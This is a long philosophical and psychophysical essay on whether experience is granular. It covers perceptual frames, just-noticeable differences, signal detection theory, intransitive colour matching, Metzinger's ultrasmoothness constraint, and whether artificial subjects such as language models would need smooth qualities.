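### From periodic sensitivity to frames

Experience could be continuous even if sensitivity rises and falls modestly. In Pilipenko and colleagues' experiment, people still detected 69 percent of the targets shown in the worse half of the cycle.

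Discrete frames do not require sensitivity to vary. A camera whose shutter stays open for the whole of each frame records a flash equally well whenever it occurs, and the timing affects only which frame the flash ends up in. The evidence for frames therefore has to come from how people group events in time, not from a phase effect on detection. A clear null result from #EEGManyLabs would not refute frames.

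Recordings of early brain responses give some reason to doubt that alpha groups events. Samaha and Romei cite experiments in which alpha phase mostly changed the size of the first visual responses, not their timing. They also cite evidence that people with faster alpha did not have earlier responses. They think these results could favour rhythmic over discrete perception. The brain might still group events at a later stage, which these early responses would not reveal.

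An experiment with two flashes separated by a fixed gap could provide convincing evidence of discrete frames. If frames last 100 ms and the gap is 20 ms, the flashes should look successive only when the first one falls in the last 20 ms of a frame. With a gap of 40 ms, they should look successive when it falls in the last 40 ms. As the gap grows, the range of phases at which the flashes look successive should therefore start earlier, but always end at the same phase, where the next frame begins. Perception should change suddenly at both edges of this range. A smooth rise and fall in sensitivity might also make the flashes easier to separate at some phases than others, but it should not produce these sudden changes.

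Sudden changes are hard to find with EEG because researchers can only estimate a rhythm's phase. An error of an eighth of a cycle in a 10 Hz rhythm is 12.5 ms, enough to spread a sudden change over much of a 20 ms range. If the brain's delay in responding to a flash varied from trial to trial, that would blur the change further.

Three flashes would allow a test that does not require measuring phase. Suppose the flashes come 20 ms apart. If perception had 100 ms frames, a boundary would fall between the first and second flashes on 20 percent of trials, and between the second and third on another 20 percent. Because boundaries would be 100 ms apart, they could never fall in both gaps on the same trial, so apart from errors, people should never see all three flashes as successive.

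If people's ability to separate flashes instead varied smoothly, both gaps would be easier to see at moments when that ability was high. If the two gaps were independent and each had a 20 percent chance of being seen, people would see all three flashes as successive on 4 percent of trials, and shared moments of high sensitivity would raise that figure. Seeing one gap should therefore make seeing the other more likely if sensitivity varies smoothly, but less likely if perception comes in frames. The experiment would be difficult because responses to such closely spaced flashes overlap and people might judge the series as a whole. It would also need to control for masking between the flashes.

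If the predicted pattern appeared, it would show that people perceive flashes in frames. To extend the conclusion to vision as a whole, researchers would have to find the same boundaries when people judged other things, such as whether a colour changed before or after a shape moved.

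## Whether a just-noticeable difference is a step in experience

If experience has steps of quality, the JND might measure their size. Suppose someone cannot tell 100 grams from 101 but notices a change at 102. The first two weights could feel exactly alike, with the feeling of heaviness increasing by a step somewhere before 102, but the result alone does not show this.

*A Shared Intuitive (Mis)understanding of Psychophysical Law* (Sanford and Halberda, 2023) reports a survey of 37 psychology undergraduates and 100 adults recruited online. Both groups tended to think that people can only guess when a difference is small enough, for example when judging whether a bag with 3,000 grains of sand is heavier than one with 3,001. But in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people briefly saw two groups of dots and judged which had more. With 50 dots against 51, they were right 51.3 percent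 of the time, which was reliably better than chance. Other researchers had put the limit at about 8 against 9. It takes about 6,000 trials for a score of 51.3 percent to be two standard errors above chance, so smaller experiments could easily have missed the effect.

Sanford and Halberda separate this limit on performance from a physiological limit and a limit on awareness. Adding one hydrogen atom to a pound weight probably has no effect on the nervous system of the person lifting it. A larger difference might affect people's answers even though they feel they are guessing. Even a limit on awareness of differences would not show that the experiences are the same, since someone can fail to notice that two experiences differ.

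### A noisy value for every stimulus

Signal detection theory explains how people can do better than chance on such small differences. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces its central idea to Fechner, who assumed that the same weight feels slightly different each time someone lifts it:

x = μ + e

Here x is how heavy the weight feels on one occasion, μ is the average for that weight, and e is a random error from noise in the nervous system. If you hold 20 grams in one hand and 18 in the other, the 20-gram weight will usually feel heavier, but occasionally the errors will be large enough to reverse the order. If you then say the 18-gram weight is heavier, the theory treats your answer as an accurate report of how the weights felt, not a guess.

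The sensitivity measure d′ is the distance between the two averages relative to the noise:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the error. In a two-choice test you pick whichever weight feels heavier. Both feelings contain errors, and the difference between two independent errors varies √2 times as much as one error does, as the psychologist James Cattell noted in *On Errors of Observation* (1893). The chance of a correct answer is therefore

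P(correct) = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. A d′ of 0 gives 50 percent, 1 gives 76 percent and 2 gives 92 percent. The curve rises smoothly, and at no point on it do people start to notice a difference.

The conventional JND, at 75 percent correct, is the point on this curve where d′ is about 0.95. *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes limit human stereopsis*, a study of depth perception, used a d′ of 1 to simplify the calculations. Raising the criterion to 90 percent correct raises d′ to 1.81, which nearly doubles the JND without changing what the observer experiences.

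In *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885), the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow tested the idea on themselves. They reasoned that if errors are random, people should judge the stronger of two pressures correctly more than half the time, however small the difference. They used a post-office scale to press on a fingertip with a quarter of a kilogram, then changed the pressure by between 0.5 and 6 percent and changed it back. The colour of a shuffled playing card determined whether the pressure went up or down first. The subject said which it was and rated his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant it seemed nonsensical to answer.

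With the smallest set of differences, Jastrow gave a confidence of 0 on 1,560 of 1,675 trials, but he was still right on about two thirds of them. Peirce and Jastrow found that their errors overall roughly followed the bell curve, and concluded that there was no threshold.

It is less clear what Jastrow felt on those trials. He and Peirce thought he had faint sensations of difference that he overlooked. Sanford and Halberda allow for this kind of degraded awareness, but also for a threshold in consciousness that does not appear in behaviour. Wixted, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, argues against thresholds because people's confidence comes in many degrees, as it should if the underlying signal varies continuously. But confidence could track a continuous brain signal that is not conscious. Fechner called his noisy values feelings, but the equations work equally well if they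 describe an unconscious stage before experience.

### How far steps and noise differ

Peirce and Jastrow briefly considered whether sensation might grow in discrete increments as the stimulus grows smoothly. They dismissed the idea as gratuitous and thought it could not explain a constant threshold. Their results count against a fixed threshold but are compatible with steps in sensation whose boundaries move.

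Suppose the feeling of heaviness has steps of width Q, and the boundaries between steps drift so that every position is equally likely, much as in the theory of neural quanta. There is no other noise. You choose correctly when a boundary falls between the weights and guess otherwise, so the formula has the same form as the one for judging order with Stroud's frames. For a difference Δ no larger than Q:

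P(correct) = ½ + Δ / (2Q)

Accuracy reaches 75 percent when Δ is half of the step size Q. So even if experience has steps, the JND at this criterion is only half a step. With a criterion of 90 percent, it would be four fifths of a step.

If both models have the same JND at 75 percent correct, they make these predictions:

| Difference between stimuli | Noise without steps | Steps without noise |
|---|---|---|
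| A quarter of a JND | 56.7% | 56.3% |
| Half a JND | 63.2% | 62.5% |
| One JND | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| One and a half JNDs | 84.4% | 87.5% |
| Two JNDs | 91.1% | 100% |
| Three JNDs | 97.8% | 100% |

Small differences are nearly useless for telling the models apart. At half a JND, their predictions are so close that it would take about 19,000 trials to separate them by two standard errors. At two JNDs, 50 trials might be enough. An observer with noise and no steps would get all 50 right in only about one set in a hundred, while one with steps and no noise would always do so.

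### What real curves show

May and Solomon (2013), in *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function*, collected results from six studies in which people judged which of two patterns had more contrast. They described each observer's accuracy with a standard formula:

P(correct) = 1 − ½ exp[−(Δ / α)^β]

Here α sets how large a difference the observer needs, and β sets the shape of the curve. When both patterns were clearly visible, β was usually between 1 and 2, with a median of about 1.4. A curve with that median β and a JND at 75 percent would reach 92 percent at two JNDs, close to the 91 percent expected from noise and well short of 100.

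The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because this formula always gives a smooth curve that approaches 100 percent gradually. Fitting it to the step model's straight line would smooth away the corner at the top and give a β of roughly 1.5 to 2, depending on which differences were tested. Bell-shaped noise gives a β of about 1.25 if the brain's response grows in proportion to the stimulus. The median lies between the two.

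May and Solomon explain this by proposing that the noise may not follow a bell curve. If its distribution is the same for every stimulus, their analysis suggests that extreme errors are rarer than they would be on a bell curve. They also show that, when the brain's response is proportional to the stimulus, a plot of accuracy traces out the distribution of the noise. A continuous system would therefore produce the step model's straight line if its noise were flat, with every value between −Q and Q equally likely, so even a perfectly straight line would not prove that experience has steps.

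Errors on easy comparisons do not prove that experience lacks steps, because observers sometimes lose concentration. An observer who does so on 4 percent of trials and then guesses between two answers will average at most 98 percent correct. Experimenters could allow for this by including very easy comparisons. Errors caused only by lapses should be as common at six JNDs as at two, whereas errors caused by noise should almost vanish at six.

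A realistic step model would also include noise before the steps. Suppose random errors shift the difference between the two stimuli, with a standard deviation half the width of a step. If the JND is again the difference that gives 75 percent accuracy, accuracy would be 63.0 percent at half a JND and 92.3 percent at two. The large gap between the models shrinks to about one percentage point, and an experimenter would need more than 2,000 trials at two JNDs to detect it. *Psychometric functions for temporal discrimination* reports a similar problem in comparing two formulas for judgements of duration. Simulations showed that distinguishing the formulas would take a large but feasible number of trials, far more than earlier studies had collected.

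As the noise grows relative to the steps, the two predictions become practically identical. Two-choice experiments might therefore rule out coarse steps, but they could not detect steps much finer than the noise.

### When A matches B and B matches C

Philosophers have a separate argument against treating an unnoticeable difference as no difference in experience. It uses three colour patches, A, B and C, that run from red towards orange. A looks the same as B, and B looks the same as C, but A looks different from C. If looking the same meant having the same experienced quality, A would share its quality with B, and B with C, so A and C would also look the same, which they don't.

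Matching apparently is not transitive, meaning that patch A can match patch B, and B can match patch C, without A matching C. If patches matched whenever they fell in the same step of experience, and only then, matching would be transitive, because A and C would both be in the same step as B.

Speaks (2009), in *Intentionalism and phenomenal continua*, notes that if a long series of patches from red to orange is possible, each matching the next, then so is a series of three, even though the long series seems more plausible. We can find the three by comparing each patch in the long series with the first until we reach one that looks different. That patch matches the one just before it, which matches the first.

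In the 1970s Crispin Wright argued that there must be cases where A matches B and B matches C but A looks different from C, because people's powers of discrimination are finite and unnoticeably small changes can add up to a noticeable one. Delia Graff Fara disagrees in *Phenomenal Continua and the Sorites* (2001). She argues that if two things look the same, then the way they look is the same, so if one looks red the other does too. We would have to give up these truisms if matching were not transitive, and she thinks nothing in experience forces us to. If she is right, any series from red to orange must contain neighbours that look different.

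De Clercq and Horsten (2004) defend Wright in *Perceptual indiscriminability*, arguing that Fara misunderstood what he meant by a continuum and that finite discrimination itself implies that such continua are possible, given a plausible assumption about the physical world. Their case is strong if "A matches B" means that people cannot tell A from B, but weaker if it means that A and B produce the same experience, because experiences may differ in ways people cannot detect.

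Nelson Goodman had already separated those two meanings in *The Structure of Appearance* (1951). He held that two qualities are identical only if they match exactly the same qualities. If A and B match each other but C matches only B, then A and B are different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, he rejected the idea that anything indubitable is given in experience, so he could accept that people misjudge their own experiences when they compare two patches directly.

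Goodman's own system is granular. He tried to order a finite set of qualities, and in a finite order each quality has a next one. Neighbouring qualities can match, so his steps can be smaller than a JND. But he assumed that the set was finite, and the same test for identity could apply to a continuous range.

Michael Dummett drew a more radical conclusion in 1975. He took sameness of appearance to be nothing more than matching, so he concluded from the failure of transitivity that the idea of phenomenal qualities was incoherent. David Armstrong used the same failure to argue against sense data, the inner objects that some philosophers thought people perceive directly. Deutsch (2005), in *Intentionalism and intransitivity*, keeps phenomenal character but says that having the same character is not transitive. "Same character" then cannot mean that two experiences share the same quality, and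 seems to mean something more like close similarity. None of these conclusions follows if Goodman is right that matching and sameness are different.

Diana Raffman answers that how a patch looks depends on what people compare it with. B may look one way beside A and slightly different beside C. B can then really match both A and C, but because its appearance differs between the two comparisons, they don't settle whether A and C look the same. This is plausible for side-by-side comparisons, since colours do look different against different surroundings. It is harder to apply when all three patches are in view together, though shifting attention from one pair to another could still change how B looks.

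### Matching with noisy judgements

Noise is a simpler explanation of many apparent failures of transitivity. Suppose patches A and B are 0.6 JNDs apart, and so are B and C. In the noise model, people tell A from B on 66 percent of trials, B from C on 66 percent, and A from C on 79 percent. If we count two patches as matching whenever people score below 75 percent, A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C. The average experience could still be different for each patch. The failure comes entirely from the cut-off, just as two people can each be "about the same height" as a third without being about the same height as each other.

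Matching becomes transitive under a stricter definition, in which two stimuli match only if people would be exactly at chance in telling them apart over endless trials. In the noise model, only stimuli that produce the same average value would then match. Matching is also transitive in the model with drifting steps, because any difference, however small, sometimes straddles a boundary.

Noise also makes Goodman's test harder to use. Morrison (2015), in *Triangulating How Things Look*, argues that visual noise undermines the view that people can discover a hidden difference between patches A and B by comparing each with a third patch, C. If A matches C on one trial but not on another, a single set of comparisons may reveal chance variation rather than a stable difference in how the patches look. Averaging over many trials removes that variation, but the average may not describe any particular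 experience.

Benj Hellie argues that colour perception is inexact, and that this makes indiscriminability non-transitive. In *Exactness, inexactness, and the non-transitivity of perceptual indiscriminability*, Pelling (2008) replies that Hellie has not shown that colour perception is inexact, but defends non-transitivity to some extent on other grounds.

Showing three patches, A, B and C, at once might help to test for steps. Suppose people have steps, compare all three patches using the same boundaries, and call two patches different whenever they fall in different steps. Apart from slips, they should never judge A the same as B and B the same as C but A different from C. An observer without steps could easily make those three judgments. If the patches produced values of 10, 11 and 12, and the observer ignored differences smaller than 1.5, only A and C would seem different from each other.

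But this pattern would rule out only the simplest step theory. In the theory of neural quanta, people ignore a change of one quantum, so A and C could differ by two quanta while each differed from B by one. Raffman could also say that B's appearance changed as people moved from one comparison to the next.

### Whether the JND limits the precision of experience

A related debate concerns how precise experiences are. In *The Puzzle of Perceptual Precision* (2015), Block describes the precision of a representation as the range of values it attributes to something. Seeing someone as between 5 feet 8 and 5 feet 10 is more precise than seeing them as between 5 feet 6 and 6 feet. Either percept could change smoothly, because its range can shift gradually, so an imprecise experience need not be granular.

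Block originally used the JND in an argument about attention. When people attend to a striped patch with 22 percent contrast, it can look the same as an unattended patch with 28 percent. Someone who thinks that what an experience is like depends on what it represents could say that both experiences represent a range of contrasts that includes both values. Block objected that the JND at these levels is only about 2 percent, so a difference of 6 percent is easy to see. He thought there was no single way for something to look if its contrast was 22 percent plus or minus 6.

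The philosopher Jeremy Goodman took this to mean that an experience cannot be less precise than the just-noticeable difference, and criticised the inference. Block agrees that the inference would be a mistake but says he did not intend it. One percept might attribute a contrast between 4 and 98 percent, and another a contrast between 4.1 and 98.1 percent. A person might be able to tell the two apart because they differ, even though both are extremely imprecise.

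People can also detect a difference between two stimuli even if they experience both the same way. When two guitar strings are slightly out of tune, their combined sound pulses at a rate equal to the difference in their frequencies. Strings at 440 and 441 Hz pulse once a second, even if a listener would hear the same pitch from each string alone. Papineau makes a similar claim about neighbouring colours. Block doubts that such special mechanisms explain the effects of attention. These effects occur for contrast, colour, speed, size and several other properties, and persist when people compare a patch with one they remember. He thinks they are better evidence that the percepts differ, but they still do not show how precise each percept is.

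Fink's commentary on Block, *Phenomenal Precision and Some Possible Pitfalls*, uses the JND in the opposite direction. It proposes the JND as a lower bound on the range of an experience, so that an experience is at least as imprecise as the JND. For example, people can reliably distinguish the pain caused by heat of 480 millicalories per second per square centimetre from the pain at 660, but not from the pain at 640. Fink infers that one kind of pain experience covers everything from 480 to 640.

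Block replies that being able to tell two things apart is neither necessary nor sufficient for a difference in experience. The guitar string example shows that it is not sufficient. It may not be necessary, because telling things apart also involves cognition, which might have no access to a small difference in how two things feel.

The problem with matching supports Block. People cannot reliably tell 480 from 640, and presumably not 640 from 700, but they can tell 480 from 700. If every pair they could not tell apart felt exactly alike, the pains at 480 and 700 would feel alike too. If Fink instead says that the ranges overlap without being identical, the pains at 480 and 640 would differ slightly after all.

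Fink's bound also depends on where the experimenter sets the JND. With a criterion of 75 percent correct, the difference between 50 and 51 dots is far below the JND, yet people told them apart slightly more often than chance. Fink could say that they did so unconsciously, which may be true, but supporting this would take evidence about awareness, which a JND based on correct answers does not provide.

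Block prefers to ask how far a stimulus can change, in ideal conditions, without changing what the experience is like. If a line could tilt by one degree either way before its apparent tilt changed, the precision would be plus or minus one degree. He admits that nobody has defined ideal conditions without assuming some of what the definition is meant to explain. His proposal defines precision but gives experimenters no way to measure it.

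### Qualities as points or regions

Goodman's attempt to order qualities led to a more general idea, the quality space, in which each quality is a point and similar qualities lie close together. Clark's *A Theory of Sentience* uses these spaces to describe how things appear. Orange, for example, lies between red and yellow because it resembles each of them more than they resemble each other. Researchers can build a quality space from people's judgements of matching and similarity without deciding whether it has finitely many points or is continuous.

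Lee (2021), in *Modeling Mental Qualities*, argues that points in a quality space cannot represent how precise an experience is. A tomato may look a particular crimson when seen straight on but only vaguely red when seen out of the corner of one's eye. Points cannot capture this difference in precision because they have no size. Lee proposes modeling qualities as regions of the space instead. The crimson experience occupies a small region, and the vaguer one occupies a larger region around it.

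Regions also give a natural model of matching. Suppose three experiences cover the ranges 10 to 14, 13 to 17 and 16 to 20 on some scale, and two experiences match if their ranges overlap. The middle experience matches the other two, but they do not match each other, so matching is not transitive. Sameness still is, since all three experiences are different. This result does not require noise, although a realistic model would need to include it.

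The width of a region and the size of the steps between regions can vary independently. Experience would be imprecise but not granular if a region four units wide slid smoothly along the scale, and precise but granular if a region a tenth of a unit wide jumped two units at a time. A JND measured in a two-choice test could reflect the width of the regions, the steps between them, the noise in each judgement, or some mixture of these.

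## Whether granular experience would free artificial subjects from the demand for smooth qualities

If human experience turns out to be granular, in time, quality or both, it might be unreasonable to expect an artificial subject to experience anything smoother. That depends on what Metzinger means by ultrasmoothness, which has less to do with steps than the name suggests.

Metzinger (2004), in *The Subjectivity of Subjective Experience*, lists seven features of conscious experience that a representational theory has to explain. One is ultrasmoothness, the homogeneity of the simplest sensory qualities. In his analysis, an experience of a particular shade of red represents an elementary property and has no internal structure. A person can attend to the shade and act on it but cannot form a concept of it, because memory does not retain anything so specific. Metzinger calls this "discrimination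 without categorization" and takes the point about memory from Raffman. For example, a customer in a paint shop can see that one sample is slightly redder than another and reach for it but, if shown one of them the next day, may be unable to say which it is.

Metzinger speculates that the neurons detecting an object's features fire in synchrony, and that some higher-level mechanism reads out the result.

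### Whether the constraint covers machines

The features Metzinger calls constraints are primarily constraints on theories. A note restricts his list to healthy human beings who are awake. He does allow for a different list that covers machines, since he says elsewhere in the paper that researchers must choose which class of systems to explain, and gives humans, macaques and certain artificial systems as examples.

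His book *Being No One* (2003) contains ten constraints. Metzinger (2005), in *Précis*, a summary of the book, picks out three that together produce the most basic form of consciousness, which he describes as the presence of a world:

- Information is available to many processes at once, such as attention and the control of action.
- The system experiences everything as happening now.
- The system cannot recognise its model of the world as a model. Metzinger calls this transparency.

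Metzinger's three conditions for consciousness do not include ultrasmoothness, his separate constraint on simple qualities. He deliberately left his work on simple qualities out of the summary, so the constraint's absence from most of the text means little. But he presents the three conditions as enough. A system that met only these would experience one undivided world, frozen in a single moment. On his account, then, an artificial subject could apparently be conscious without meeting the ultrasmoothness constraint.

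He later described in a book what it would take to build an "Ego Machine", an artificial conscious subject. According to a review of the book, Conscious Entities' *the ego tunnel pt 1* (2009), the first requirement is an integrated and dynamic model of the world.

Homogeneity might be essential after all if transparency depends on it. Stafiniak (2012), in *Reading Thomas Metzinger*, quotes a passage from *Being No One* on what would happen without homogeneity. People could look into the processing that produces their sensations, and the surface of their world "would start to dissolve". They would then experience the world as a simulation that their brains keep generating from scratch, and would no longer meet the third basic condition. If Metzinger is right, an artificial subject needs qualities smooth enough to hide how it produces them.

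Stafiniak doubts that transparency is a single property. One part of it is simplicity, meaning that attention cannot reach any further detail, and another is givenness, meaning that things seem to be simply there. Simplicity can occur without givenness, because someone who realises that they are dreaming still experiences simple colours but no longer takes the scene for real. For an artificial subject, the question is whether the reverse is possible, so that it could inspect its own processing and still take its world for real, and the dream example does not answer this.

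### The grain problem

Metzinger's constraint is his version of the grain problem, which goes back to the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. Sellars's example was a pink ice cube, which looks pink all the way through. The brain is made of colourless particles, so it is hard to see how a brain state could be the even pink a person experiences. Lockwood, in *The Grain Problem*, follows Bertrand Russell in assuming that introspection reveals some brain states as they are in themselves, and he distinguishes three difficulties. First, a pure violin note seems much simpler than the activity of billions of neurons. Second, experience as a whole does not seem to share the brain's spatial layout, even roughly. Third, very similar neurons somehow produce experiences as different as a sound and a flash. Lockwood argues that the first difficulty cannot be solved by comparing the brain to a newspaper photograph,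 whose dots merge into even greys at a distance, because the mind cannot stand back from itself as a viewer can from a photograph. Roelofs (2020) collects similar statements by later philosophers.

The problem of explaining smooth qualities applies to brains as well as machines. Brains and chips both consist of separate parts, so an explanation of how neurons give rise to a uniform pink would also explain how separate parts can do so.

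### The argument from granular experience

The reasoning that would free artificial subjects from the constraint runs as follows:

1. Human experience is granular.
2. If experience is granular, it does not represent simple qualities as ultrasmooth.
3. An artificial subject's experience need not be any smoother than human experience.
4. Therefore, an artificial subject need not represent simple qualities as ultrasmooth.

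The third premise is reasonable if the only reason to expect smooth qualities in a machine is that people have them. The second premise is much weaker because "smooth" can mean at least three things.

Smoothness might mean that a quality has a continuous range of values, so that between any two levels of brightness a subject could experience a third. Evidence about just-noticeable differences (JNDs) could bear on this, since having only a few brightness levels would limit how well people tell lights apart. But noise also limits this, and a continuous scale with noise can produce the same JND as a scale with steps.

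Smoothness might instead mean that a single quality has no parts the subject can notice, which is what Metzinger describes. This is independent of the first meaning. Someone who could experience only three levels of brightness would have extremely granular experience, but each level could still be perfectly even. Conversely, two trombonists sliding upwards together produce a continuous range of chords, yet a listener can hear two notes in each chord. A JND is a difference between two stimuli, so we cannot infer from it whether the experience of either one has parts.

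The third possibility is that experience has no gaps in time. Evidence about frames could bear on this only if it showed that experience itself came in frames. Even then, each frame could begin exactly when the last one ended. If someone looked at an unchanging red wall for two seconds, 20 frames of 100 ms would all contain the same red. They would not make the red flicker or give it a texture, and a time label could represent the red as having lasted throughout.

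The second premise is therefore false for the kind of smoothness Metzinger describes. Experience could be granular and still satisfy his constraint, so granular experience would not free an artificial subject from it. But granular experience would remove one reason for requiring an artificial subject to have a continuous range of qualities.

### If people have only a hundred colours

Papineau's view challenges the constraint more directly. Metzinger describes shades that people can tell apart but cannot categorise. Papineau denies that people experience such shades. He thinks people have only about a hundred colour responses, plus a separate detector for finer differences.

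If Papineau is right, people can tell colours apart without categorising them, but only by comparing them. Each of the hundred or so colours they experience could be free of parts, but people could learn to recognise and name them, so these colours would not fit the rest of Metzinger's description. He would have to rewrite the constraint for human colour vision, and it would make no sense to hold a machine to the original. To match people, a machine would need only about a hundred colour responses and a way of comparing neighbouring regions. Papineau's argument is about how many colours people experience, not what each one is like, so it leaves open whether the machine's orange would have to seem free of parts.

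Danilova and Mollon's results suggest that people have many more responses than this, because they compare colours well even when the colours are far apart. If so, people do experience fine shades, and a machine that matched them would need more values than it could remember or name, but not infinitely many. An ordinary digital camera records 256 levels each of red, green and blue, which gives nearly 17 million combinations. A program could compare two of these values exactly, then keep only the nearest of 11 colour names for each. It would discriminate without categorising in roughly Metzinger's sense. This doesn't suggest that the camera sees anything, since Metzinger didn't intend his constraint to be sufficient for consciousness.

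### A machine with 256 levels of brightness

Brightness provides a simple test of how many values a machine would need. Suppose that an observer can just notice a 2 percent change throughout a range in which the strongest light is 100 times as intense as the weakest. The formula for counting JNDs gives:

ln(100) / ln(1.02) = 232.6

The range therefore holds about 233 JNDs. An 8-bit code has 256 levels, and hence 255 steps between them. If the machine spaces these levels evenly on a logarithmic scale, each one stands for a light more intense than the last by a factor of:

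100^(1/255) = 1.018

With logarithmic spacing, each step is about 1.8 percent, slightly less than one JND. If the levels were equally spaced in intensity, the lowest step would be a 39 percent increase, or about 17 JNDs, and the highest would be 0.4 percent. Keeping every step below 2 percent with equal spacing would take 13 bits.

The match shows that a discrete code can carry brightness differences about as fine as those a person reliably notices, but not that people experience 233 levels, because the count depends on the criterion for noticing a difference. With a criterion of 90 percent correct instead of 75, the same range would hold only about 122 just-noticeable differences for the same observer.

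Steps smaller than a JND are not invisible either. If noise is what limits the observer, comparisons between neighbouring levels should give these results:

| Bits | Levels | Size of each step | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 3.7% | 89% |
| 8 | 256 | 1.8% | 73% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.45% | 56% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 0.11% | 51.5% |

With eight bits, an observer would pick the brighter of two neighbouring levels almost three times out of four. More bits bring the rate closer to chance, but no finite number brings it exactly to chance. A machine that registered every difference that could affect a person's answers would therefore need a finer code than the count of just-noticeable differences suggests.

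The levels of a code also don't fix what a machine can represent. Suppose the true intensity is a quarter of the way from level 137 to level 138, and random noise as wide as one level is added before the sensor rounds to the nearest level. The sensor will register 137 about three quarters of the time and 138 otherwise. No single reading can be 137.25, but the machine can estimate that value by averaging many readings, so the content is finer than the steps of the vehicle that carries it.

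Whether level 137 would seem smooth is a separate question. In binary, 137 is 10001001. If the machine could attend to these eight digits individually, a single brightness would have parts. A slowly brightening light would seem strange, because going from level 127 to 128 changes all eight digits (from 01111111 to 10000000), while going from 128 to 129 changes only one. But the machine might be able to attend to the brightness and compare it with others without access to the digits, in which case it would find no parts in the brightness.

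Smoothness of this kind depends on what a system can access, not on how many levels it has. Adding a ninth bit would double the number of levels without making any of them smoother. The calculation also does not show whether such a machine would experience brightness at all.

### Failing to find parts and finding none

One could object that this makes smoothness too easy to achieve. A machine with no access to a quality's parts fails to represent them, which is different from representing the quality as having no parts. Similarly, a catalogue of fabrics describes them as even if its texture column reads "none", but not if it has no such column. Metzinger's word "structureless" could apply to either case.

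The philosopher C. A. Hooker used a similar distinction against Sellars. Landy (2019), in *Sellars's Argument for an Ontology of Absolute Processes*, quotes his objection that people infer "we experience a colour as not complex" from "we do not experience it as complex", although the second does not imply the first. Landy answers that Sellars never drew this inference, because he took homogeneity to be part of the concept of colour from the start.

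Sellars took it so seriously because of the difference between seeing and thinking. Someone who sees a red book and someone who has only heard about it can both think that there is a red book over there, but for the one who sees it, red is somehow present as well. Sellars argued that materialists who believe only in colourless particles cannot account for this. He held that every part of a coloured thing is also coloured, so colour cannot be an arrangement of colourless things. He concluded that particles and colour experiences both belong to a more basic reality made up of what he called absolute processes.

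Landy defends homogeneity as a necessary condition of any possible experience. If that is right, the condition would apply to artificial subjects as much as to people. The argument from granular experience could not exempt artificial subjects, because even granular human experience would have to be homogeneous.

An experience can be homogeneous in Sellars's sense and still be granular. If a red patch consisted of a thousand smallest regions, each red and none divisible in experience, every part of it would be red, as his condition requires. The patch would not be a true continuum. Sellars did describe the pink of the ice cube as a continuum, but that is an additional claim. His objection to particles is that they are colourless, and it would still apply if there were infinitely many of them.

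James McGilvray objected that homogeneity might be a manner rather than a property. Landy illustrates this with a freshly painted bench, which need not contain anything fresh. Similarly, something could be homogeneously red without there being a further thing that is homogeneous, and perhaps colourless particles could behave homogeneously. A chip might then process an even patch of red uniformly without containing anything smooth. Hooker also questioned why a scientific theory of colour must preserve homogeneity, even if the everyday concept includes it.

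Dennett went further in his 1981 reply to Sellars, which Landy discusses, and denied that pink obviously exists in the sense Sellars needed. He thought the difference between seeing pink and believing that something is pink lay in how the two states come about. He has also traced the apparent simplicity of qualities to the limits of what people can discern. If vision were as poor at locating things as smell is, he suggests, a passing bird would make the whole sky seem indescribably "birdish". People can also train themselves to pick out the components of a sound or a wine that once seemed simple.

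Training is good evidence that some qualities seem simple only because people cannot discern their parts without practice. It is weaker evidence about a plain patch of red, because nobody seems to learn to find parts in it. If Dennett is right that all qualities seem simple only because of limited discernment, ultrasmoothness is easy to produce in machines. Many programs already work with summaries from other programs and have no access to the details, much as a person can use desktop icons without knowing how the disk stores the files.

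Dennett rejects any inner viewer and needs only some parts of the brain to receive less information than others. Lockwood's point about the newspaper photograph seems to count against him because limited discernment sounds like an inner eye looking at the brain from too far away. Lockwood could answer that Dennett's account explains why people judge red to be simple, but not why there is anything red in their experience to judge. The two disagree about whether explaining the judgement leaves anything out, and evidence about JNDs or frames will not settle that disagreement.

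Dennett and Lockwood would also give the designer of an artificial subject very different advice. Dennett would focus on which parts of the system have access to what. Lockwood rejects functionalism, the view that mental states consist in the roles they play in a system, so for him neither the number of levels in a program nor the access between its parts would be enough. He looks for a solution in quantum mechanics, where he thinks no level of structure is more fundamental than the others. Consciousness might then reveal a smooth aspect of a physical system that is just as real as its particles. On this proposal, the physics of the chip could matter more than the code it runs.

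Giving up homogeneity would not necessarily make artificial subjects easier to build. In *Sellars without homogeneity*, Rubenstein (2000) finds the doctrine puzzling and drops it, but still defends Sellars's conclusion that the colourless particles of current science cannot account for perceptual experience. If he is right, a designer who did not have to account for smoothness would still have to explain where colour comes from.

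### Discrete time in machines

Digital machines change state in steps, but these steps can be far shorter than any frame researchers have proposed for human vision. A 3-gigahertz processor goes through 300 million cycles in 100 ms. Some programs organise their work in longer steps.

*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) considers the large language models behind chatbots. These models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a separate computation for each. The computer could stop for an hour between two tokens and the model would still produce the same text. A brain can't stop like this because the world around it would keep changing, and a cook's pan, for example, would boil over.

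Shanahan argues that any experience such a model had need not consist of isolated instants. William James compared a consciousness of that kind to the spark of a glow-worm, which lights up one point and leaves everything else dark. But each of the model's computations takes account of the conversation so far to predict what comes next. Nothing in the model's design would prevent any experience it had of the present from including what had just happened and what was about to happen. This parallels the retentional view of human experience, on which a momentary state can represent an interval of time.

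An hour's pause would also leave no gap in what the model represents. The next computation would start from the same text as it would have without the pause, so the model would not represent the pause unless someone added the time to the text. Whether experience would stop during the pause is a question about the vehicle, and the answer would not show whether a quality represented before and after the pause was smooth.

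Shanahan finds a bigger difference in how much changes from one step to the next. A person moves through a world of stable objects, so each moment of experience closely resembles the one before, like pearls on a string. Successive tokens entering a language model do not resemble each other in this way, so Shanahan compares the model's possible experience to a necklace of beads in random colours. He suggests that such a subject would not experience change as people do, because change stands out only against something stable.

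This follows if each moment of experience contains only the latest token. But if each moment includes the whole conversation, as Shanahan's answer to the glow-worm comparison allows, successive moments could be nearly identical. A computation over 1,001 tokens would share all but one of them with the computation before it. The contrast also depends on the kind of input, not on discreteness itself. Shanahan sets aside systems that handle images, but successive video frames closely resemble each other even though they are separate.

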